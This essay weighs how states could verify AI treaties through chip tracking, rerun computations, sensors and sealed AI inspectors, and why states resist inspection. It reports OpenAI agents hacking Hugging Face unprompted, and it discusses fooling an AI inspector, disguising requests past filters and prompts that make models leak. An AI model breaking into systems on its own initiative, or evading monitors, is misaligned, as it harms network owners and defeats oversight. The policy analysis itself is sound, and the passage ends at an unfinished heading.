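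The simplest check is to count chips. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide the work into three tasks: preventing forbidden work on monitored chips, ensuring that new chips go to monitored sites, and finding chips that are already elsewhere. They expect existing proposals to be technically sufficient for the first two. Only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines used to print the most advanced chips. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a listed data center. If no other check satisfies the rival, the operator can switch the chips off and inspectors can confirm that they stay off.

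Export controls may bring some of these checks sooner. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, look for ways to confirm where exported chips are, who has access to them and whether anyone uses them for a prohibited purpose. They consider only methods that could be in place in about a year, and think these could also help monitor international agreements. A government that had already built such a system for its own trade policy would have less to negotiate and install later.

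Finding existing chips is harder. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research institute, traced about 78 percent of the world's frontier AI chips (15.7 million of 20.2 million) to the companies that own them. It had identified the buildings for only 15 percent of the chips, although it had searched only for large sites. A register with legal force should do better. An AI inspector that reads a laboratory's code would not find the missing chips. AI could help analysts search sales records and satellite images, but a state can do that on its own, with software that nobody else has to trust.

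Rerunning part of the work gives stronger evidence about what the known chips have done. The operator declares every job and stores its code, its data and regular snapshots of the model. The other side picks parts of the work at random, and a small data center that both sides have checked runs them again. If the results match the stored snapshots, the declared job took place. Baker and colleagues would combine this with power meters and similar sensors, which let the parties estimate the site's total computing. If the declared jobs add up to less than that total, the chips also did undeclared work.

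Repeating a small share of the work can be enough to detect a false account. Suppose an operator divides the 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations of the earlier example into 10,000 equal stretches and gives a false account of 5 percent of them. If the other side repeats 100 stretches chosen at random, it has a 99.4 percent chance of hitting at least one false account, by the previous section's formula for random checks. The 100 stretches are 1 percent of the work, so the shared data center would need about 500 chips to repeat them over the same 90 days. This resembles nuclear accountancy, in which inspectors track declared material through a plant. But nuclear inspectors can also take environmental samples to look for traces of past work, and a finished calculation leaves no comparable traces once the operator has deleted the files.

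Some technical problems remain. The same program can give slightly different results on different chips, so the parties have to agree on how close a match must be, and a cheater may try to hide within that margin. Another unsolved problem, according to Baker and colleagues, is how to detect code and data designed to fool partial repetition.

A perfect match also shows only that the declared program ran. In the disguised training run from the previous section, every stretch would match, because the operator handed over the real code and lied about its purpose. To address this, the parties could require every new model to start from random numbers that anyone can regenerate, and allow only approved training programs. Repeating the opening steps would then expose a disguised continuation without needing an AI to interpret the code. However, developers would need approval whenever they wanted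 to train in a new way.

Dedicated hardware could collect evidence while the chips run. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, three of them technical: security features built into the chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, and the sensors that support repeated calculations. The other three are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They think that each layer alone could verify compliance if states built it fully, and that the six would be largely independent.

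The layers would catch far more violations if they failed independently. If each layer missed a given violation 30 percent of the time, and the misses were unrelated, all six would miss it only 0.07 percent of the time. Three layers would miss it 2.7 percent of the time. Real failures would be less independent, because a government that can frighten employees out of blowing the whistle can also coach them for interviews.

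The three layers that depend on people need relatively little preparation, but how well they work depends on how many employees know about the violation and how loyal they are. The technical layers need much more research, and until then they are easier to get around. Interest in them extends to China, where Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, favors privacy-preserving cryptographic proofs and tamper-evident records of which model ran and what actions it took.

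None of the six layers is an AI inspector, although one could help analyze the data they collect. In Baker and colleagues' division of the task, a verifier has to know that developers produced their models as declared, that the declared models, code and data have the required properties, that known data centers did no undeclared work, and that there are no hidden data centers. Sensors and repeated calculations can check declared and undeclared work at known sites, while hidden data centers have to be looked for through chip tracking and intelligence. An AI inspector would matter most for checking the required properties, because that takes judgment if the rule concerns more than the size of a run.

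### What AI judgment adds to each kind of limit

The value of an AI inspector therefore depends on the rule. The table assumes that the chips in question are at declared sites.

| Limit | What the checker has to find out | Main evidence without AI judgment | What AI judgment adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | Whether the developer announced every large run | Chip registers, power readings, list of announced runs | Little |
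| Compute cap | How much work each run took, and which jobs belong to the same run | Repeated calculations, sensors, rules on how a run must start | Little if the rules are strict, more if developers may train as they like |
| Ban on automated AI research | What the company's AI systems are doing and why | Interviews, whistleblowers, limits on internal use of compute | Much |
| Cap on capabilities | What a model can do, including abilities that tests miss | Agreed tests in a shared data center | Some, mainly in finding hidden abilities |
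| Full pause on large training runs | Whether any large run took place | Chips switched off, or hardware that permits only inference | Nothing if the chips are off, little otherwise |

A pause is harder to verify if companies can keep serving customers, as most people would want, because inspectors then have to distinguish inference from training. Automated classifiers can look for differences in power draw and memory use, which requires recognizing patterns but not understanding anyone's intentions. The distinction is less clear when a company runs a model to generate examples for training another one later. Some of this might be tolerable during a pause of a few months, since the examples are of limited use until someone trains on them, but over several years a company could collect a great many.

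The parties can check a cap on capabilities by running agreed tests, without relying on an AI's judgment. But a low score may mean only that the test failed to bring out an ability, and Scher notes that nobody can currently establish an upper limit on what a model can do. An AI tester could try far more approaches than a human team, and if it found a forbidden ability, both governments could confirm the result by repeating the same steps. They would have to trust the tester only if it found nothing, and in that case each could send in its own.

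The same applies to the agents that AI Frontiers would let inspectors use to search company data. If an agent flags a suspicious job and a person confirms the finding, it hardly matters who built the agent. Trust becomes the central problem when people must rely on an AI system's report that everything is in order instead of examining the data themselves. An AI inspector designed to protect secrets would have to work this way.

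### The hard case of a research ban

A ban on AI research would demand the most from human inspectors. Scher, who works at MIRI, studies how states could verify such a ban as part of the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The treaty would restrict research as well as compute, so that better algorithms and data could not undo the limits on chips. A ban on only automated AI research would forbid less, but inspectors would have to read much the same material.

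Scher catalogs 28 mechanisms and ranks them informally by cost and benefit. For declared organizations, he ranks AI-assisted code review first, ahead of full-time, on-site human auditors. The reviewing system would screen all code, and perhaps experiment logs and research documents, but would report only findings, such as the presence of a new training algorithm in a program. On-site human auditors have a solid precedent in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has stationed inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

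The size of the workforce may explain why Scher prefers AI inspectors. He thinks tens of thousands is a reasonable estimate of the number of people able to advance frontier AI. Suppose there are 30,000, and one inspector can follow the work of 20. Then 1,500 inspectors could cover them all, which is manageable for a treaty between major powers. But if each researcher comes to direct 50 AI agents, and each agent's work takes as long to check as a person's, the same standard requires at least 75,000 inspectors. They would also have to understand code that no human wrote. Human inspectors could therefore monitor laboratories where people do the research, but not the automated laboratories that a ban on automated research is meant to prevent.

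Inspectors would have less to read if, for example, companies had to register their research plans beforehand or cap the compute they give their own agents. Such rules make violations more obvious, but inspectors still need to know whether the agents did the registered work or something else. Scher also suggests filters that check the inputs and outputs of AI models for signs of forbidden research. Users could disguise their requests to get past these, much as they already trick chatbots into answering questions that should be refused.

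To rely on AI-assisted review, inspectors would have to know that it happened every time and covered everything, which again requires trusted records and hardware. They would also have to know that nobody could manipulate the AI into giving a false answer, that it was capable enough for the task, and that it was not trying to sabotage verification. Scher recommends the method but does not claim that it is ready.

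Even a reliable reviewer would only read what the company gave it. Scher considers secret data centers the most difficult challenge, and many useful experiments need only a handful of chips. But he thinks checks at declared sites could also slow down covert projects. Someone who develops a new method on a small hidden cluster will often want to apply it on a much larger one. If an automated system reviews all training on monitored clusters for unfamiliar methods, that person has to do without the world's largest data centers.

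Automating research also makes covert projects harder to find. Today such a project needs human experts, who may talk to a journalist or reveal the work under questioning, and the job offers used to recruit them may leave evidence. Once AI systems can do the research, a covert project needs little besides chips and a copy of a capable model.

The law might achieve more than any of these checks. Scher informally estimates that if states made frontier research a crime, total effort would fall to 1 to 10 percent of its earlier level. He calls the figure speculative, and it depends on credible enforcement. The estimate would also have little bearing on a project the government itself ordered.

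### How much of the claim depends on AI

A state that wants to cheat can do so at a declared site or at a hidden one. If both routes offer the same gain and the same penalty, it will choose the one where its rivals are less likely to catch it. The chance of detection that matters for deterrence is therefore

*p* = the smaller of *p*(declared) and *p*(hidden)

The previous section supposed that an AI inspector raises the chance of detecting a violation at a declared site from 30 to 80 percent. If rivals have a 40 percent chance of finding a hidden project, *p* rises only from 30 to 40 percent. A state that could gain as much as it could lose would still do better by cheating, even if its rivals always responded. If chip tracking and intelligence raised *p*(hidden) to 80 percent too, the same inspector would raise *p* from 30 to 80 percent, which could be enough to deter that state. Hidden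 projects are usually smaller and slower, so their expected gain is lower and a somewhat lower chance of detection would be enough to deter them.

The parties could raise *p*(declared) for advance notice, a compute cap or a pause without an AI inspector if they accepted foreign staff, repeated calculations and, where necessary, idle chips. AI inspectors would mainly let them reveal less, which could matter a great deal to a government that would otherwise refuse. A ban on automated AI research depends much more on AI inspectors. People can check compliance while people do most of the research, but after that no known method other than AI inspection could examine enough of the work to determine whether a laboratory was complying.

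## Why states object to AI inspectors inside their data centers

A government could agree that only an AI inspector can check a ban on automated research and still refuse to admit one. It might fear that the inspector would leak its secrets, or that a foreign program would gain a foothold in its computers. It might distrust whoever built the inspector, or object to outsiders exercising authority on its territory. An inspector that never leaked anything would remove only the first objection.

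In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain why states spend so much on weapons when agreeing on limits would save both sides money. They argue that a state can ease its rival's fear of cheating by giving it enough access to confirm compliance, but that such access often makes the state less safe. Inspectors who visit a base to look for banned weapons may also learn how to attack it.

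### When a deal is possible

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state can arm, and the other can respond with sanctions, its own arms build-up or war. Each round of secret arming costs *k* and succeeds with probability λ, and success is immediately obvious. If a round fails, the other state notices the attempt with probability τ. The arming state can raise τ by opening itself to monitoring.

Let S be the value the deal creates by avoiding an arms race or conflict. Let T be what a cheat gains by succeeding, compared with being caught and punished. Leaving out a small discount for delay, a deal can hold only if

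[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × T − k

The left side is the expected loss of the deal's benefits, and the right side is the expected gain from cheating. Suppose S is 10, T is 40, *k* is 2 and λ is 20 percent. The other state then has to notice at least 50 percent of failed attempts, a minimum that Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. If λ rises to 25 percent, the requirement rises to 73 percent, so weapons that a state can acquire quickly need closer monitoring.

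There is also a maximum, the security requirement. The more the monitoring state learns, the more it could gain by breaking the deal and attacking or racing ahead. The inspected state could also leave, by expelling the inspectors and arming openly. If the two states together expect more from these exits than the deal is worth, no division of its benefits will satisfy both. For example, if the deal is worth 100 in total and the inspected state expects 35 from leaving, the deal fails once its rival expects more than 65 from exploiting what it has learned. A deal that relies on inspection therefore requires that

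minimum transparency needed ≤ maximum transparency that is safe

If monitoring revealed nothing except compliance, there would be no maximum to how much of it a state could accept. Coe and Vaynman's model implies that the two states would then always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat and however slowly the victim could respond. This gives considerable theoretical support to the case for AI inspectors. They also suggest that a third party could avoid the trade-off by reporting only whether a state complied.

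But the model assumes that restraint saves money. A state that stops building frontier models also gives up revenue and civilian benefits. Coe and Vaynman note that between the world wars, a ban on all motor vehicles, civilian and military, would have been easier to verify than limits on military ones, but it would have hurt the economy. Their model does not capture that cost. A pause on frontier AI would be costly in the same way, so two states could trust the inspector completely and still prefer no deal.

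### Palaces, warships and missile factories

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three periods, including the years after the 1991 Gulf War, when UN inspectors searched Iraq for weapons of mass destruction. Iraq had suspended its programs by 1996 but kept obstructing inspections, almost always at sites connected with Saddam Hussein's personal security. The office that hid weapons programs also guarded him, and the United States was trying to have him overthrown. The CIA had penetrated inspection teams, and captured recordings show Iraqi officials discussing the danger. American leaders mostly took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. A government that refuses an AI inspector may likewise have nothing forbidden to hide.

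Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships by treaty without inspections, because spies could watch the ships under construction for years. They never agreed on limits for aircraft or armies, which would have required inspectors. The British Admiralty feared inspectors would discover how low its stocks of war material were, a discovery that might have made France doubt Britain's promise to defend it. A government that has exaggerated its progress in AI would have the same reason to keep inspectors out, and it might worry as much about its allies learning the truth as its rivals.

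The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty is the most encouraging precedent. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere and at any time, then realized it could not accept them on its own territory. It later proposed continuous monitoring at a single production plant, with a sensor that would show whether a departing missile was banned without revealing the details of permitted ones. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) describes how thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years, while Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Utah.

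In that case, a better instrument helped turn a refusal into an agreement, and supporters hope an AI inspector would do the same. But Soviet leaders had also decided that their generals opposed inspection mainly to hide waste and incompetence. The sensor could also measure a physical difference between missiles. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that AI has no comparable measurements that experts can check against objective standards and that would reveal harm before it happens.

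Coe and Vaynman picked cases from different periods involving different weapons. They estimate that the arms races in these cases account for almost 40 percent of all arming in the past two centuries. The cases show that the trade-off has blocked important agreements, but not how often it is the main obstacle, because Coe and Vaynman selected only three periods.

### Where data centers fall

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) explain why the trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. They rate each technology on two scales, distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. It depends on what the technology looks like, how people develop and deploy it, and how fast they can convert it from one use to the other. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology.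 Inspecting a widely used technology is riskier because the inspector may also learn about many other things.

They divide the history of 24 weapons technologies into 29 cases, since some technologies changed over time.

| Military and civilian use | Breadth of use | Cases | Example | Usual outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Narrow | 2 | Long-range missiles since 1970 | Agreements, with few problems over monitoring |
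| Easy to tell apart | Wide | 16 | Warships | Often agreements, with restricted inspections or none |
| Hard to tell apart | Narrow | 6 | Nuclear technology | Some agreements, with intrusive inspections for nuclear technology |
| Hard to tell apart | Wide | 5 | Spacecraft since 1970 | Almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the last combination the dead zone. The only agreement in it is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no standing verification system. They expect AI to fall there too, and suggest that states regulate behavior instead of capabilities, even though states would then respond only after the damage is done.

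Daley places data centers somewhere between missiles and biotechnology. A large data center is easy to recognize and uses a great deal of power, but the work inside is much harder to identify. An operator can also switch from permitted to forbidden work by starting a different program, which is far faster than converting a factory. Civilian and military uses can be integrated too, since one cluster may serve customers, researchers, intelligence analysts and the armed forces. A mixed-use data center therefore belongs in the dead zone if the limit depends on what its chips compute. Power readings don't solve this, and Baker and colleagues think that rules against specific types of development need more detailed evidence, which usually reveals more secrets.

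Vaynman and Volpe's verdict on AI is less certain than their table makes it look. Their data set leaves out components such as microprocessors and technologies that only enhance other weapons, so their forecast for AI extends the theory beyond the cases they tested. Technologies can also move between groups. In the 1960s, American analysts struggled to tell Soviet military missiles from space rockets, but this became much easier once the Soviet Union put the missiles in underground silos and kept launching space rockets from large, well-known sites. Satellites moved the other way in the 1970s, when armies and businesses found many more uses for them.

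Governments can reduce the number of secrets inspectors might accidentally see by keeping military work in separate data centers that are not inspected. This separation will become more expensive as more of the armed forces depend on shared clusters.

### Better analysis also means better spying

AI inspectors should in theory reduce the access a rival needs, because they can learn more from the same evidence. Daley replies that the same analysis also reveals more secrets. Reports that seem harmless could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of chip failures could show how reliable a country's computing is. A rival could combine these reports and records with satellite images, job advertisements and publications. It could also store them until it had better AI systems to analyze them.

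Suppose a rival needs 60 units of access to be confident that the host is complying, and the host can safely give 80. A new AI system then doubles what the rival can detect from each unit but triples the secrets it can infer. The rival now needs only 30 units, but the host can safely give only about 27, so they can't reach a deal. On these assumptions, better analysis leaves more room for agreement only if it improves detection more than it improves spying.

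Daley thinks that politics would then make the problem worse. A host that fears spying restricts the data it provides, which leaves its rival less certain that the host is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the rival's capital then demand stronger proof, which requires more access and gives the host more to fear. He recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Neither number was based on a technical measurement. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspectors.

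His argument works best against arrangements that hand data over. A sealed AI inspector would give the rival only its three fixed answers, so improving the inspector would not expose more of the host's secrets. In the example, detection would double while the secrets inferred from each unit of access stayed the same. But nothing could stop the rival from comparing the answers with intelligence it gathered elsewhere.

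### Filterability and its limits

Daley proposes filterability as a remedy: the parties should be able to separate evidence of compliance from everything else a monitoring channel might reveal. The host should also be able to check what the channel collected, kept and passed on, so that it doesn't have to rely on inspectors' promises to ignore what they shouldn't see.

Nuclear scientists have worked on a similar problem, which is how to check that a warhead is genuine without revealing its design. They can make sensitive measurements behind an information barrier, a system that protects the data from the inspectors. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) describes a method that adds a mask whose composition the inspectors don't know. They can compare a warhead with a trusted reference copy but cannot work out how either is built. The paper warns that some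 measurements contain so much information that it is hard to prove none of it is sensitive. An AI inspector that reads millions of lines of code has the same problem on a larger scale, and it has no reference copy of lawful research to compare the code with.

Cryptographers' ideal is a zero-knowledge check, which reveals nothing except whether the claim being checked is true. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) looks for zero-knowledge checks that are also much faster than repeating the original work. It notes that earlier research found limits on fast checks for computations that consult an outside source, even when nothing has to be kept secret.

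Showing that an AI inspector leaks is also easier than showing that it doesn't. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) distinguishes finding one prompt that makes a language model leak from certifying that the chance of a leak stays within a bound for every prompt in an agreed range. One leaking prompt proves that an inspector is unsafe, but failing to find one proves little. For an AI inspector, the prompts include any code or document that a laboratory might contain.

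Limiting the inspector to a few fixed answers avoids much of this problem, but the problem returns when a government wants reasons for a finding.

Daley admits that nobody has shown filterability to work against a state. He cites research that measured and reduced leaks in six verification tasks, all much narrower than verifying a whole treaty. He thinks some leakage is unavoidable, and no safeguard inside the data center can control what a rival infers from other sources. A sealed AI inspector would still be the most promising way to achieve filterability for rules that require judgment.

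### Keeping military secrets out of reach

Businesses as well as armed forces have blocked inspections to protect secrets. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied in the 1990s against a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing trade secrets. The paper recommends that data center inspections cover only the largest clusters and protect such secrets carefully.

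The nuclear industry accepted far more inspection. In 1967, West German officials feared that the Soviet Union would use international inspectors to steal nuclear technology from Western companies. But they also saw that inspections could show Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb, and so make an attack less likely. A nuclear plant reveals little about the rest of a country's armed forces, Vaynman and Volpe point out, but a data center used by those forces could reveal much more.

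Harack and colleagues call the transparency–security trade-off the central political challenge for some AI agreements. The usual remedy, which they advise where possible, is to keep AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is a partial precedent. Inspectors had extensive access to reactors and centrifuge plants, but Coe and Vaynman note that the deal did not provide for monitoring military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives.

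Suppose 5,000 of the 50,000 chips at the site in the earlier example do military work. If the government moves them elsewhere, inspectors can examine the other 45,000 without seeing that work. Exempting those 5,000 from inspection would not help the state cheat quickly, because they would need about 19 months to reach the cap. An exemption for 50,000 chips would be a serious loophole, and the rival would need some way to confirm how many chips were exempt.

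Keeping military work at separate sites and limiting AI inspectors to narrow answers would probably address most of a government's reasonable fears about its secrets. But an honest answer might still expose a state that has been bluffing about its capabilities. These measures would also do little for a state whose commercial laboratories cannot work separately from its armed forces.

### A foreign program in national infrastructure

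A host state also has to worry about sabotage. An AI inspector with control over a cluster could corrupt a training run or switch off the chips during a crisis, and hiding data from the inspector would not prevent this.

China has already raised this fear about ordinary chips. On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors, or hidden means of access or control, in the H20, a chip designed for Chinese customers to comply with American export controls. The regulator pointed to calls in the US Congress for location tracking in exported AI chips. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors allowing remote access or control, and later added that building them in would be a gift to hackers.

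The regulator published no proof of a backdoor, and China may also have wanted its companies to buy domestic chips, so the dispute is weak evidence that the H20 was dangerous. It better illustrates how easy such an accusation is to make and how hard it is to disprove, even for a company that wants to keep its customers. Chip location tracking is also one of the first checks that supporters of verification want to introduce. A government that publicly suspects location tracking in a chip its own companies want to buy would probably be even more suspicious of an inspector supplied by Washington.

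OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 without being told to, which gives hosts another reason to worry. A rival could send an inspector in good faith, and the inspector could still cause harm on its own initiative, for example by breaking into a part of the network it found suspicious. The host would find it very hard to tell such an accident from a deliberate attack.

The best protection is to run the AI inspector in the sealed room from the earlier example, on machines the host owns and powers. The inspector reads copies of the records and cannot touch the working cluster, and the host can cut the power if the inspector misbehaves. This protection does not depend on the inspector's good behavior, which matters because software restraints failed in the Hugging Face case.

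Someone still has to attach the devices that record what enters and leaves the cluster. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* aims for a system that operators could quickly add to existing data centers. The host would want to examine each added device for hidden functions. If the host builds the devices, its rival will want to examine them too. Simple parts make the devices easier for both sides to examine.

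An AI inspector that reads records in a sealed room can therefore overcome most of this objection. A host would find it much harder to accept an AI system that supervises its data center continuously and can stop suspicious jobs. Such a system would respond to violations faster, but the host would have to give a foreign program control over the cluster.

### Who built the inspector

States have rarely asked a neutral party to check an agreement between two of them. The database behind Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* covers 99 inspection mechanisms created between 1959 and 2015. The parties inspected each other in 58 of the 61 bilateral mechanisms, but in only 53 percent of the multilateral ones. Another 26 percent of the multilateral mechanisms used a body that the treaty had created, and 21 percent used an existing outside body.

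Distrust of outsiders could explain the pattern, but so could convenience. Andersson Sundén and colleagues, who worked with the same data, point out that two states can manage mutual inspections, while hundreds of visits between many states would be hard to coordinate. Treaties with many mechanisms also influence the result more than treaties with one, because the data count each mechanism separately. The figures show what rivals have been willing to sign, but they don't show that rivals would reject a neutral inspector.

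The historical pattern suggests that each side should build its own AI inspector. An American model would examine Chinese data centers, and a Chinese model would examine American ones, so neither government would have to rely on a report from the other's model. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would similarly have the United States and China each run an independent verification effort, supported by declarations, monitoring data and inspection results, although it does not depend on AI inspectors.

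Paired inspectors create a new problem over who may see the models. If China can study the American inspector beforehand, it can practice deceiving it. If each new way of disguising a forbidden run had a 1 percent chance of fooling the model, 300 independent attempts in private would give China a 95 percent chance of finding at least one that worked. But if the United States keeps the model secret, China cannot search it for hidden instructions.

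One way around this problem is to fix the order of events. Each state could prepare a pool of inspector models and give the other side a hash of each. The host would commit to its records before a random draw decided which model reads them, so it could not tailor any deception to that model. The host would have to trust the sealed room and the limits on the model's answers to contain any hidden instructions. Harack and colleagues recommend a similar division, with transparent infrastructure and secret test content. The inspector's owner would also need assurance that the host could not copy the model while running it, since a copy would help the host deceive later inspectors. Using an older model would reduce the loss if it were copied.

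Two rival governments could probably accept such an arrangement, but other states would find the reports less convincing because each would come from a model that one of the rivals had built. This matters if the penalty for cheating depends on those states' cooperation. A neutral body has an advantage here. In the Uppsala data, institutions ran only 21 percent of all the mechanisms but carried out 9 of the 13 challenge inspections, which follow a suspicion of cheating.

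Coe and Vaynman warn that states may doubt a third party's impartiality or fear that a rival has infiltrated it, as the United States reportedly did with the UN inspectors in Iraq. States would have the same suspicions about a neutral AI inspector, and few organizations could build one. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that inspectors at the main nuclear and chemical agencies earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers in frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An international agency might be unable to match those salaries and have to adapt a model from an American or Chinese company, and the other country would then have to decide whether to trust it.

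### Authority over one's own territory

Some governments would object even to a completely trustworthy inspector, because they want to decide who may examine what on their territory. The United States kept this power when it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which provides for international inspections. The 1998 law that implements the treaty lets the president refuse an inspection of any American facility if the president determines that the inspection may threaten national security interests. Congress would probably want the same exception for data centers, which are likely to hold far more military secrets than chemical plants.

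The exception has not stopped the United States from hosting routine chemical inspections, so a right of refusal need not make a treaty useless. But enforcement would be much harder if a state could refuse inspections freely. Suppose an AI inspector detects 80 percent of the violations it is allowed to investigate, and a cheating host blocks three inspections out of four. The chance of detection falls to 20 percent, and even a perfect inspector would raise it only to 25 percent.

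The history of arms control gives little reason to expect governments to give up this authority easily. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) examined 128 arms control agreements and found that nearly 40 percent had no oversight. States made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Wan and colleagues conclude that verification needs mutual trust at a time when both sides feel highly vulnerable. Fear of uncontrolled AI might make two states feel vulnerable, but it would not give them that trust.

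In a separate analysis, the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), the Uppsala center that maintains the database, expects oversight of frontier AI to stay selective. It thinks states could adopt reporting duties and checks triggered by particular events, but that deep access to systems and training data would be much harder to implement and justify. The center adds that strong political support can change how much verification states accept, as it did for the Open Skies treaty on observation flights. Koopmanschap and Barten, who are fairly optimistic about the technology for tracking chips, acknowledge that legal, commercial and sovereignty problems may limit verification before technical ones do.

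The host country's own law could impose most of the verification requirements. In the arrangement Daley describes, each government would require its laboratories and data centers to keep tamper-evident records, and a jointly run technical body would receive only a narrow selection of them. With an AI inspector, the host's officials could run the machines and supervise every visit, while the treaty would set the questions in advance. The foreign government would receive the answers but could not give orders to the host's companies. This would look much less like foreign control of the data center, and a legislature might find it easier to approve.

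Automatic inspections would require states to give up more control. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that unusual computing activity should trigger an inspection without any state having to make an accusation, because states often hesitate to accuse a country that has a powerful ally. This would make inspections more reliable, but a government that insists on approving each one could hardly accept it.

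A compromise would let the host refuse any inspection, as long as the other parties were automatically notified. The parties could agree beforehand that repeated or unexplained refusals count as a breach. Drafting such a rule needs no advance in AI, but a host that accepts it gives up much of the protection the American exception was meant to provide.

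## States that refuse inspection or leave the agreement

When a host refuses an inspection, other states have to guess whether it is hiding a forbidden training run or guarding a military secret unrelated to the agreement. Supporters of AI inspectors think cheap, discreet inspection would make the guess easier, because honest states would have fewer reasons to refuse. A state that refused would then look guilty, which might persuade it to join.

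### What a refusal would reveal

Suppose 20 percent of states intend to cheat, and all of them refuse inspection. The other 80 percent are honest, but 60 percent of those refuse too because inspection would expose too many of their secrets. Out of 100 states, 20 cheats and 48 honest states refuse, so

chance that a refusing state intends to cheat = 20 / (20 + 48) ≈ 29 percent

Now suppose that with an AI inspector, only 10 percent of honest states, or 8 states, refuse. The chance that a refusing state intends to cheat rises to 20 / (20 + 8), or about 71 percent. When the agreement is between two rivals, these percentages represent one government's beliefs about the other.

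There are just as many cheats as before, but a refusal now justifies a stronger response. A rival that gave up its own restraint over a refusal would be reacting to a cheat 71 percent of the time, up from 29 percent. Honest states that foresee this have another reason to accept inspection, and each one that accepts makes the remaining refusals stronger evidence of cheating. Similarly, when sellers can cheaply prove the quality of their goods, buyers come to assume the worst of any seller who doesn't.

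The calculation assumes that every cheat refuses inspection, but a state with a covert project elsewhere could safely let inspectors into its declared sites. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog argues that China would gain from joining Plan A and running a covert project even if the project failed, because the agreement would slow American progress. If half of the cheats accept inspection, a state that refuses has a 56 percent chance of being a cheat. Of the 82 states that accept, 10 are cheats, so acceptance would no longer prove good faith.

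The number of honest states that refuse inspection may also fall by less than optimists hope. A sealed inspector protects research secrets, but a government may still fear sabotage or the exposure of a bluff. Iraq kept obstructing inspectors in the 1990s after suspending its weapons programs. If 40 percent of honest states still refused, the chance that a refusing state was cheating would be only 38 percent.

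Other governments may refuse inspection because they reject the limit itself. Suppose 20 percent of states intend to cheat, 30 percent openly reject the limit, and 50 percent would keep to it, and that every state in the first two groups refuses inspection. An AI inspector that cuts refusals in the last group from 60 to 10 percent raises the chance that a refusing state is a secret cheat only from 25 to 36 percent. A state that openly builds frontier models gives its rivals as much reason to abandon their own restraint as a state caught cheating would.

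### A limit that one side does not want

Friedman's bargaining objection is that monitoring can help determine whether a state has broken an observable obligation, but cannot give the state a reason to keep accepting that obligation as technology, leaders and relative power change. If the leading state loses too much by holding back, or the trailing state sees the terms as containment, better verification will not produce a deal.

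Suppose, in a simple bargaining model, that the benefits of advanced AI are worth 100 to the United States and China together, and that a deal would preserve all of them. In a race, the winner gets all 100, but each country loses 10 by racing. If the United States thinks it has a 75 percent chance of winning, it expects 65 from a race. If China thinks it has a 25 percent chance, it expects 15. Any division of the 100 that gives the United States more than 65 and China more than 15 is better for both than a race.

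But suppose China puts its chance of winning at 50 percent. It then expects 40 from racing, and the two countries together want at least 105 when there is only 100 to divide. An AI inspector can prevent cheating from reducing the 100, but it can't increase the total or correct either country's belief about who would win. Publishing the research might correct those beliefs by showing both governments who is ahead, but an inspector that reports only on compliance is designed to withhold that information.

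Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project behind Plan A, accepts part of this. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarize, he says that Chinese leaders probably don't take loss of control over AI very seriously and probably believe time is on their side. As long as they believe both, he doesn't expect them to want a deal. He thinks the United States may be even less likely to want one, because a country in the lead tends to believe things are going well.

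Friedman doubts that a better understanding of the danger would be enough to secure an agreement. He argues that Chinese leaders could fully understand the risks and still prefer weaker AI under their own control to an international scheme that exposes research, constrains the armed forces and weakens the Communist Party. In the United States, companies own the laboratories, Congress controls the money, courts would hear property claims, and a formal treaty would need the Senate's consent. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, all important to the chip supply chain, would want something in return for their cooperation.

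Kokotajlo replies mainly that negotiators can change the terms. Under Plan A, the United States gives up its lead in algorithms but locks in its lead in compute. He considers this concession smaller than it looks because he assumes that Chinese intelligence already obtains most of the algorithms. If either side still finds the terms too generous to the other, they can trade something else.

Kokotajlo also argues that restraint would benefit the country that exercises it. A state can control its nuclear weapons fairly well, but it might lose control of advanced AI, or a president or chief executive might use it to seize power. In the example, suppose both governments come to think they would each lose 20 from a race instead of 10. The United States then expects 55 from racing and China 30, which leaves 15 to share even though both are as confident of winning as before. Kokotajlo's argument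 therefore shows that a deal could become possible if both governments became more afraid of the race, but an AI inspector doesn't increase that fear.

### The odds its authors give Plan A

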